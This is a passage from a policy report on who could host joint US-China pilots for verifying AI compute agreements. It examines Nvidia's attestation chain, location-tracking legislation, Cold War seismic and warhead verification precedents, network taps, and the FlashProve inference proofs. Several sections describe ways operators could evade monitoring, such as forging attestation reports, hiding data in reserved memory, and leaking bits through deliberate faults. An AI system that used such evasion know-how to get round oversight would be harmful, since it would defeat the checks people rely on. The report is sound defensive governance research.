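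Without Nvidia's help, a pilot's red team would first have to repeat this work. A hostile state might skip it by stealing the documents, so the red team could easily know less than the attacker it was imitating.

Nvidia also controls what the chip can be made to do, because the chip loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. If a pilot needed the chip itself to keep a new kind of record, such as a tamper-proof count of its calculations, Nvidia would have to add the feature.

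### From a key in the chip to Nvidia's servers

Attestation starts during manufacture, when the maker burns a secret number, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the key is unique, nobody can change it, and only one of the chip's security processors can read it. The verifier has to trust that nobody kept a copy, because anyone who had one could use an ordinary computer to sign a report in the chip's name, with any contents they chose.

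When the chip starts up, it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. The verifier can't read most of that firmware, so they have to trust that Nvidia hasn't signed a version that gives false reports.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the chip produces the report. Each time the chip starts, it creates a new attestation key and certifies it with the device identity key. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip includes it in a report on its firmware and settings, which it signs with the attestation key. Because the number is different each time, the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

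To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, each of which authenticates the key below it. Nvidia's certificate is at the top. The verifier therefore has to trust Nvidia to guard its master key and to issue certificates only for real chips.

To check that the firmware is the approved version, the verifier compares the report with a list of reference values, because a valid signature alone does not show this. Nvidia publishes the list on its own server, according to the wiki of the internet standards body IETF. It also runs a service for checking whether a chip's certificate is still valid. Nvidia could therefore make doctored firmware pass the comparison by listing it as approved, or make an honest data centre fail by withdrawing a certificate.

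Customers can also leave the whole check to Nvidia. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, explain that Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service fetches the reference values, checks the certificates and returns a signed token with the result. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this arrangement. It may well be the best choice for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company, but a Chinese verifier who used it would have to trust Nvidia's assessment of its own chips.

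Someone other than Nvidia can do some of these steps. Intel runs an attestation service that can check the chip's report without forwarding it to Nvidia, although the service still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A pilot could save the reference values before it began, so that nobody could alter them partway through. No similar precaution would help with the fuses or the firmware.

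The verifier also has to trust a second vendor. Nvidia's system works only alongside confidential computing on the server's main processor, which usually comes from Intel or AMD, also American companies. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a chip's attestation doesn't reveal where the machine is. Researchers have also found weaknesses in protections of this kind.

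Attestation is still useful alongside other evidence. Most companies could not forge an attestation report without help from Nvidia or a very capable attacker, so attestation may be good enough for claims that American developers make to one another. It is much weaker evidence between governments, because the American government might be able to compel Nvidia to help forge a report.

### The H20 and the missing backdoor

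On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or take data from it. The regulator did not publicly describe the alleged backdoors, but it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely.

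China could have won the argument by revealing a backdoor in Nvidia's chips, but it did not. Nvidia had no way to win, because "no backdoor" is a negative claim, like "no training", and is harder to check. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits, and even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the change. The working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

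The accusation may have been partly tactical, since the Chinese government also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Even if it was, a pilot's organisers would face the same problem, because the government could repeat the accusation whenever it disliked a result, and Nvidia still couldn't disprove it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Vietnam Star. The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users.

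The text allows several methods, including inspections of data centres, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. For the signals, a server at a known location typically sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away, but a slow reply proves little about the chip's location. The server also has to know that the reply came from the right chip, so this kind of location check needs a secret key in the chip, as attestation does.

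In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account warrants some caution. If he is right, Nvidia let its trade association cast doubt on something its own staff considered feasible.

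By then Nvidia already had its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It introduced the tool in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring large numbers of chips, and insisted that it contained no "kill switch" (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

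According to the Chinese-language World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the tool is a small program on the customer's servers. It involves no satellite positioning in the chip and no remote shut-off, so it is less intrusive than "chip tracking" suggests. It sends its data to a cloud platform that Nvidia runs, and American export inspectors can use the results. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person after delivery.

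Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026, but its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the bill already included the Act, while Newsroom America described the Act two days later as only under consideration. On 3 December the head of an advocacy group told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

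The Act would let the government find diverted chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year by proposing that anyone running advanced processors must have a licence, which each chip would have to verify before it connects. This check would be close to the remote control that China's regulator feared and that Nvidia said did not exist.

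### Nvidia as host between Washington and Beijing

If Nvidia invited American and Chinese engineers to test a network tap at one of its sites, the Chinese engineers would have to assume that anything Nvidia learned about their methods could reach the Commerce Department. Nvidia's new compliance measures include a team for national security and global intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). An American company has good reasons to help enforce American law, but a host that does so will struggle to reassure China.

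Events in November 2026 made this harder. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports about his affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the United States is investigating for alleged smuggling. American intelligence officials reportedly considered her a Chinese asset. Huang has said he does not believe that, and Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the White House has a say in who runs the company.

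Many in Congress have the opposite worry, that Nvidia is too close to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could hold such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US and Chinese governments could each reject Nvidia's findings for a different reason, so being suspected by both does not make it neutral.

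Nvidia would also have a commercial interest in the findings. If a red team at its site learned to forge attestation reports, customers who rely on the feature would want to know, and the Chinese regulator would claim to have been right. Nvidia would have a strong motive to delay that result, which might be the most valuable one the pilot produced. Nvidia might also exaggerate how well attestation works, because an agreement that required it would oblige data centres to buy chips that support it. The dispute over location checks suggests that organisers should not rely on a vendor's public statements about what is feasible.

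Even the hardware for a matching trial in China would be hard to get. The United States had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* puts Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres near zero. A verification method that depends on Nvidia's attestation would therefore miss a growing share of the computing power that an agreement with China has to cover.

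### Huawei from the American side

Much of that computing power will come from Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. If Huawei offered an attestation service built like Nvidia's, an American verifier would have to trust that Huawei had kept no copies of the keys, had signed firmware that reports accurately, and was publishing correct reference values from a server in China. Congress is unlikely to accept that from a company the United States put on its export blacklist in 2019, especially when a committee chairman doubts that even American chip companies can manage without perpetual oversight.

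Huawei would be no better than Nvidia as a host. American engineers would worry about Chinese intelligence at Huawei, much as Chinese engineers would worry about the Commerce Department at Nvidia. The Americans might also face legal trouble at home, because the department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules. An American team would need written permission before working with the chips.

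If each vendor hosted a trial of its own chips, the visitors could at least retaliate against bad behaviour, as the American and Soviet teams could in 1988. But the Soviet scientists in Nevada brought their own seismic recorders, and visitors who relied on the host's attestation would have no comparable instrument of their own.

### Checking from outside the chip

Cankaya's working paper on mutually trusted chips, cited earlier, tries to supply the visitors' own instruments. It assumes that each state distrusts any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after an inspection, so the evidence has to come from outside the AI chips.

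A request to the AI servers arrives through an optical fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, sends a copy of the light to a network tap, which hashes the data without interpreting them. The tap sends the hash out through another fibre, where a second splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the two hashes, so it would notice if the tap sent out anything other than the correct hash.

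The light could still carry a hidden message, for example in small changes in timing or wavelength. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on in batches or at random times. The operator could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter lets the verifier's device compare what it sent with what the operator passed on. Both sides have to inspect the splitters, but these contain no software or circuits that could conceal tampering.

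For the later checks on random samples, a sealed room in the operator's facility holds two sets of computers, one trusted by each side. Both sets re-run the work and check it against the rules, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. The operator would have to corrupt the verifier's computers to hide a violation, and the verifier would have to get past the operator's computers to smuggle out secrets.

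The verifier's computers could still leak one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, because the absence of a result would itself be a signal. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum rate of such faults. A hundred faults would leak a hundred bits, while a large model's weights take up tens of trillions, so nobody could steal a model this way. But a single bit might reveal, for example, whether a company has finished training its next model.

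The scheme is a draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Guards, cameras and sensors must ensure that the servers have no other connection to the outside. Much of the traffic on the tapped link is logins and routine maintenance, and it is unclear how much of that the operator can account for. The rule about domestic chips also suits the United States and China much better than Kenya or Norway, which would have to rely on an ally's processors.

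Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a $3 million rack-scale system, those limits are $300,000 and $30,000. The equipment should also take weeks or months to install, whereas new AI chips take years to develop. Amodo's Sheffield rack is a similar retrofit.

### What the outside method still needs from Nvidia

A pilot of this design would not have to rely on Nvidia's assurance that its chips are trustworthy, but it would go much faster with the company's help.

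Documentation would help most with the rounding differences that complicate recomputation, because Nvidia has not released the source code for much of the software that determines the order in which its chips add numbers. Cankaya cites a system, Verde, that gets identical results on several Nvidia chips by fixing the order of addition and using a more precise number format. But that format is slower than the ones companies normally use for large models. To test a rack at commercial speed, the pilot's engineers need to know which rounding differences the ordinary software can produce.

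When an output fails to match, Nvidia's engineers could help explain why, since they may recognise a known driver bug or a failing memory chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors the health of its chips, so the company should know better than anyone else how often such faults occur. A pilot with a single rack would need years to collect comparable figures. The engineers should give their opinion to whoever keeps the test plan, who should decide whether to count the mismatch as cheating.

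The pilot also needs interfaces, meaning supported ways for outside software to control or read the hardware. A memory wipe proves little if the firmware reserves memory that the wiping program cannot reach, because an operator might hide data there. If the organisers later want to tap the links between the chips, they will need Nvidia's proprietary format for the data on those links.

The pilot's engineers can test most of this help themselves. For example, they could check Nvidia's description of the rounding by running the same calculation on chips they had bought. But they have no similar way to check whether anyone has a secret copy of a device key.

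### Jobs for a vendor

Nvidia's simplest job is supplying the hardware. The organisers should buy chips from ordinary stock, preferably through several dealers, and choose at random which ones to use. This would make it difficult for Nvidia to prepare special units for the trial.

It can also lend engineers as advisers, provided that the builder and the red team get the same answers in writing. Foster's account of his talks shows why the answers should be written down. The Chinese participants should get them too, although American export rules may require a licence to share some answers.

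If the pilot includes attestation, Nvidia will have to build and run that part, and a red team from outside Nvidia should attack it. The red team should tell Nvidia about any flaw first so that it can prepare a fix, just as Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team. The contract could allow Nvidia 90 days, for instance, after which the red team would publish the flaw even if the fix wasn't ready.

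Nvidia could reasonably host rehearsals without a rival present, such as measuring how much a tap slows down a rack. When a pilot tests whether China should believe an American claim, Nvidia should not own the building, choose the attacks, classify the anomalies or certify the result. Huawei could supply and advise on a rack of Ascend chips under the same terms.

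## Universities and scientists' groups: from the 1986 seismic stations to AI research

If Nvidia and Huawei only supply chips and advice, someone else has to provide a site that engineers from both countries can enter. Scientists arranged this kind of access in 1986, two years before their governments did in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 9 July that year, American seismologists opened a monitoring station at Karkaralinsk, near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that often sued the American government.

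### Six weeks from signature to seismometer

Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda that nobody could verify. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, thought that seismometers just outside the Nevada Test Site could detect even small explosions, but he expected nobody to fund a project that monitored only the United States. He recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that a colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

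Cochran had few Soviet contacts, but Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had better ones. After talks with von Hippel, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev on science, agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Cochran presented his plan there on 22 May, and by 28 May Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had signed an agreement. DeWind had briefed the State Department before he left. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, replied with a short letter asking him to keep American policy in mind. Because Whitehead didn't say no, the NRDC took the reply as permission.

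It is less clear what permission Velikhov had. Cochran (1987) said in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Soviet government had approved the basic idea by 28 May, but in 2026 he recalled that Velikhov went ahead without all the permissions he needed and never got them. When the American team reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go to the test site. Cochran and Velikhov got round this by signing a memorandum saying the research could succeed without recording any nuclear tests. On 9 July, the day the station opened, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party formally backed the project (CPSU CC, 1986).

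The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, mostly from foundations. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego lent the first instruments and then ordered more than $600,000 worth of better ones. Scripps and the University of Nevada sent the field teams, and Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado directed the research. The Soviet side drilled the boreholes, built the vaults and supplied electricity and housing. The American government mainly contributed an export licence, which it issued in little more than a week.

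### What the stations recorded

The teams set up three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. They chose granite hills, and the Soviet side drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep for the best seismometers, because background noise limits how small an explosion can be detected and the ground is quieter at that depth. A country could also cheat by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the signal. Archambeau and two colleagues had argued that high-frequency waves would still reveal such an explosion if there were enough quiet sites and the waves travelled well through the rock. Early data from Kazakhstan fitted both assumptions.

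The stations also helped with an old dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit. The rock deep under the Kazakh site absorbs less of a seismic wave than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal at distant stations if it explodes in Kazakhstan. Analysts who ignored the difference overestimated Soviet yields, and the US government had accused the Soviet Union of violations partly because of those overestimates. The new stations could record Nevada explosions, whose yields the US government knew, and so measure how much energy the waves lost on the way. Cochran said the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

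When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and another came the day after to allow the restart. The scientists had trouble getting back to the remote stations, so in the first weeks the stations were down about half the time. This did not bother Cochran much, since the project was meant to show that seismologists could detect secret tests, and he now got advance notice of these ones, which no American had received before.

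That defence is fair for a demonstration, but sealing the instruments would be disastrous under a real treaty, because a state could explode a second, undeclared bomb in the meantime. An AI company may well ask to unplug a network tap during a sensitive job, and the test plan should count every hour it is unplugged as unmonitored.

The United States was the more obstructive of the two governments. In September 1986 it held up visas for five Soviet seismologists. It then told them they could not visit the proposed station sites unless they first went to the Nevada Test Site to watch an explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method that Washington preferred. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported another reason, that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government. The seismologists refused the CORRTEX trip and were allowed seven days in the country. While in California, they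 chose the Nevada station sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

None of the 1986 seismic stations was on the test site. A university hosting an AI pilot would likewise control access only to its own buildings, and a foreign ministry could stop the pilot by refusing visas to foreign participants, without mentioning AI.

By April 1988 the visa dispute was over and three stations were running in Nevada. Each side had by then watched the other's stations detect chemical explosions of 10 tons or more, and members of Congress had attended the tests in Kazakhstan. The two governments began their own experiment that summer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had attended the 1986 workshop but did not speak. He may have learned something there, but nobody has shown that the stations led to the official experiment, and the US government still used it to promote the method it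 had always wanted.

A Senate aide later drafted legislation that moved the American side of the project to Air Force funding, and the NRDC dropped out. The NRDC and other scientists went on to hold workshops with Soviet officials. At one of them, in Washington in October 1991, Mikhailov met Thomas Neff, the physicist behind the deal under which Russia turned 500 tons of weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Cochran says "we were no longer needed" once the two countries' weapons laboratories were inviting each other.

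### A warhead on a cruiser

In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to test ways of verifying limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but they did not follow through, so Velikhov arranged for the use of a Soviet warship. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta in the Black Sea, Soviet and American scientists tried seven kinds of radiation detector on the cruiser *Slava*, which carried a single nuclear missile for the test. According to *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran, 1989), the American government opposed the exercise because the Navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to board its ships next.

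The American team put a germanium detector on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 and estimated that they could have done so from about 4 metres away. They acknowledged that shielding could hide a warhead, though inspectors might find the shielding.

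Soviet scientists flew neutron detectors past the ship in two helicopters. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) divided the ship into ten zones and counted a zone as suspicious if its signal rose well above the normal variation in background radiation. From about 30 metres, the detectors measured 6.9 counts a second above background in the missile's zone, against a threshold of 2.5. From nearly 80 metres, they measured 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7. The paper leaves out the problem of concealment.

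Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead, though one of them detected the ship, apparently from the natural radioactivity in its steel. A Soviet academician had claimed that such detectors worked at distances of kilometres, and a day of tests at sea refuted this more thoroughly than the theoretical studies had.

The hosts had limited the germanium measurement to 10 minutes, and a KGB officer watched the Americans to enforce the limit. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) describes how Cochran and Steve Fetter got about 24 minutes of data by adding "setup and calibration periods" before the official count. They exceeded the limit even though they were friendly scientists whose hosts had taken a large risk for them. A limit on what an AI verifier may record should therefore be built into the instrument, because an escort will not be enough to enforce it.

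The extra minutes mattered because the two sides disagreed about what the data revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to work out the warhead's design from its gamma rays and found that many designs fitted equally well, including ones with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that a short measurement could not expose sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Scientists at Livermore looked for the best match in a library of American designs, and Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of warhead. He doubts that this did any harm.

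The university physicists had tested what they themselves could learn, and a weapons laboratory with secret knowledge learned more. Similarly, if an academic team fails to reconstruct a model from network traffic, that shows only that people without a frontier company's know-how can't do it. The company's competitors have that know-how and might succeed.

The experiment did not lead to an inspection system. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, turned down a proposal to store the ships' tactical warheads ashore, partly because he saw no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, President Bush and Gorbachev made parallel promises to remove these weapons from their surface ships, without any joint verification.

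### Whose propaganda?

Critics of scientists' diplomacy say that governments use it, and the Soviet government did so in 1986. In its resolution, the Central Committee told the party's propaganda department to promote the project and ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television coverage of a station and the American scientists there. Velikhov later brought visiting congressmen to a secret radar and a plutonium reactor to advertise Gorbachev's policy of openness.

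In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, a San Diego scientist on the project said he strongly suspected the Soviet side of having motives "other than just scientific" and wanted to keep his distance from the NRDC's politics. He still thought the experiments were worth doing. That seems right, because the Americans had brought their own instruments and Soviet press coverage could not change the noise a seismometer recorded in a granite borehole.

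Governments have more room to distort the choice of experiment. The Soviet side got a promise that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and the American side tried to turn young seismologists into an audience for CORRTEX. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the stations by Amramina and Pilipenko, concludes that non-state organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. That gives the scientists slightly too much credit, because the project was private only on the American side. Soviet politicians approved it, and one of Gorbachev's advisers ran the Soviet side.

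A Chinese partner today would probably be in a position similar to the Soviet Academy's. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. The network did not seem to be set up to test models itself, so a pilot would also need a Chinese laboratory.

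There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Organisers can't disprove either charge, but they can let both sides keep complete copies of the data and publish without the other's permission, so that a government that wants to exploit the pilot can't block results it dislikes.

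### A joint paper on US-China verification

The US and Chinese governments have left room for scientists to cooperate first, as they did with the seismic stations in 1986. After their September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. But experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to discuss technological cooperation.

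Unofficial talks have helped start official ones before. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019 helped bring about the official meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises a similar series of talks for leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares this series to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons.

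On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation and ask how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that somebody can check. One of the authors, Saad Siddiqui, worked at the Safe AI Forum and Oxford, and another, Sören Mindermann, at the Quebec institute Mila, when both contributed to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

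Shih and colleagues sort verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. Oversight presumably relies on people with a right to look, such as inspectors and auditors. A proof would show mathematically that a computation happened as declared. The network taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues are an example of infrastructure, since they collect evidence from a data centre's cables.

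The scholars treat the question of whether both countries could trust the research and development as separate from whether a mechanism works, and this is the most useful part of their work for choosing a host. They also say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. The history supports this. The seismologists used instruments that universities already owned, but still needed an export licence, visas and a Central Committee resolution.

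Chinese and Western authors agreed on the text, which is an achievement, but the paper doesn't commit anyone to opening a building. In 1986, by contrast, the seismic instruments were in the ground six weeks after the agreement was signed.

### FlashProve, a proof that anyone can check

Universities have already helped build one verification tool. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a system by Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The system produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, so a customer could check whether a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

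The operator first publishes a commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file that ties the operator to one set of weights and takes about 39 minutes per model to prepare. For each reply, the operator then computes a proof that those weights produced the text. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights. For a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

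The verifier does not need to trust a key inside the chip, so this claim, unlike attestation, does not depend on Nvidia's honesty. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and found that a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as the reply itself, or 94 times at the heaviest load. No company will prove every reply at that rate, but proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 9 per cent to GPU time, just inside the 10 per cent ceiling that Cankaya proposed for monitoring equipment.

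Proving only a sample of replies could be quite effective. At the prover's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 chip could produce the 3,200 proofs from the earlier network-tap example in a little over eight hours. That would give the same 96 per cent chance of catching at least one wrong reply if one in a thousand were wrong. The verifier would have to pick the replies after the operator had recorded them all, and a tap that hashes the traffic could enforce that order.

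FlashProve can't show what else the chips were doing. An operator could prove every reply it sent while training a new model on another rack.

The team released the code, the protocol and the formal proofs under an open licence, so engineers in Beijing can examine them without asking permission. They will find gaps, some of which Anthropic itself points out. The system exists in three versions (the paper, a protocol written in the proof language Lean, and the software that runs), and the team does not promise that they match. It wrote a slow second verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one, but it has no equivalent reference for the prover. A flaw in the verifier might let a false claim through. The operator relies for now on the prover, which has been checked less thoroughly and might leak the operator's weights if it has a flaw.

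FlashProve was a collaboration with a company that could one day have to prove its own claims. The open release offsets much of this potential conflict of interest, because a university with no stake in the result can rerun everything.

### Could a university host the rack?

Universities are more open than weapons laboratories and chip companies. They already employ foreign researchers, their staff expect to publish, and visitors from China are common in their computer science departments. A university's independence still needs checking, especially if an AI company pays for the laboratory or donates the chips.

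Hardware is a bigger problem than it was for the seismologists. FlashProve's prover runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with plenty of ordinary memory, hardware that many departments own. But a pilot needs a rack-scale system, for example to test whether the timing of messages between chips reveals a model's structure. Few universities could buy such a system and then let outsiders take it apart, though they could host one that a company had donated outright.

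Export controls may limit whom the university can let in. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. They generally exempt research that its authors are free to publish. A published tap design should therefore cause little trouble, but the university might need a licence before showing Nvidia's confidential interface documents to a Chinese colleague. If it signed a secrecy agreement to get those documents, it could also lose the exemption for the work that used them. The organisers should settle this before they choose the equipment, and prefer parts with public documentation even if they are slower. They should not count on getting a licence as quickly as the NRDC, which got one in a week.

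The most serious gap is that universities and scientists' groups have no red team with a state's capabilities. Academics tend to study whether a method works before they study how a government would defeat it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, says it has not investigated active concealment enough, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other. Belyaev and colleagues also left concealment out of their Black Sea work. University security researchers can find many flaws, but they can't bribe a guard or alter a chip at the factory, as a government could.

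Openness carries a risk here too, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could help evaders. A university should still publish, but it could first give the builders time to fix a flaw, as the contract suggested earlier would give Nvidia.

Some AI researchers want to start with military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that governments may accept monitoring of computing power more readily if it covers only military uses. That may be true, but military data centres are the least likely to admit university researchers, and a pilot on a campus could not replace one at a military site.

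A university is a good host for a first pilot on a civilian claim that uses an open-weight model and equipment with public designs. Two hosts would be better, one in China and one in the United States or Europe, each with its own rack and visiting engineers from the other. The Chinese rack would probably have to use domestic chips, which would at least show whether the method depends on Nvidia's. Both governments should get copies of the tap to attack in private. Before anyone ships equipment, the universities should have written permission for the visits from both governments and an agreed rule on when, if ever, a host may switch the instruments off.

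## Testbeds of 2026: a European research institute and a Sheffield workshop

Two small companies had begun building AI verification pilots by August 2026. The startup Lucid Computing was setting up a testbed inside a European research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Amodo was fitting out a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in Sheffield, England. Both are closer to a full pilot than AISI's enclave trial was, because they are meant to check what whole machines have been doing, not just one program.

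### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing divides its testbed into four parts. The institute provides a working cluster and lets the company place monitoring equipment in the path of live jobs. Lucid provides the devices that gather evidence. An independent red team, under the institute's authority, tries to defeat those devices. The fourth part is a set of publication rules, which must be in place before testing starts.

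Each round of testing begins with a claim, for example that the cluster ran only inference during a certain month. The claim determines which devices Lucid combines, what evidence may leave the building and what the red team tries to break. The first round uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each and covers claims about where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded.

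A small management card in each server starts up before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server an identity that an auditor can match to a physical location, and signs a record of the power the server draws. The main processors and the AI chips then attest which software and which model they are running. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic record facts about the data going in and out, but not its contents. The operator signs a manifest that declares what the job is. A separate computer inside the cluster compares all these records with the manifest and issues a receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so nobody can remove one unnoticed.

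Combining so many records means that a cheat has to falsify several of them consistently. An operator who forged an attestation report, for example, would still have to explain the power readings. But a rival government would have to trust both Lucid's management card and Nvidia's keys, and the low-trust design described earlier is meant to avoid relying on either. Lucid's equipment also never keeps a full copy of the traffic, which leaves less for a spy to steal but prevents anyone from later re-running a suspicious job from the recorded data.

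Within 18 months, Lucid aims to estimate the chips' computing work from their power draw with an error of at most 10%, detect when anyone moves a chip without permission, detect traffic above an agreed limit, and fix every serious flaw the red team finds.

The power target would be too loose on its own for a large data centre. An error of 10% on 16 chips is the work of 1.6 chips, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would be the work of 10,000, enough for a secret training run. The other records would have to rule out such a run. The target for flaws is also weak, because Lucid would meet it automatically if the red team found none. The institute could guard against this by planting flaws for the red team to find, as AIVEC could with the intelligence agencies.

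### The host writes the test plan

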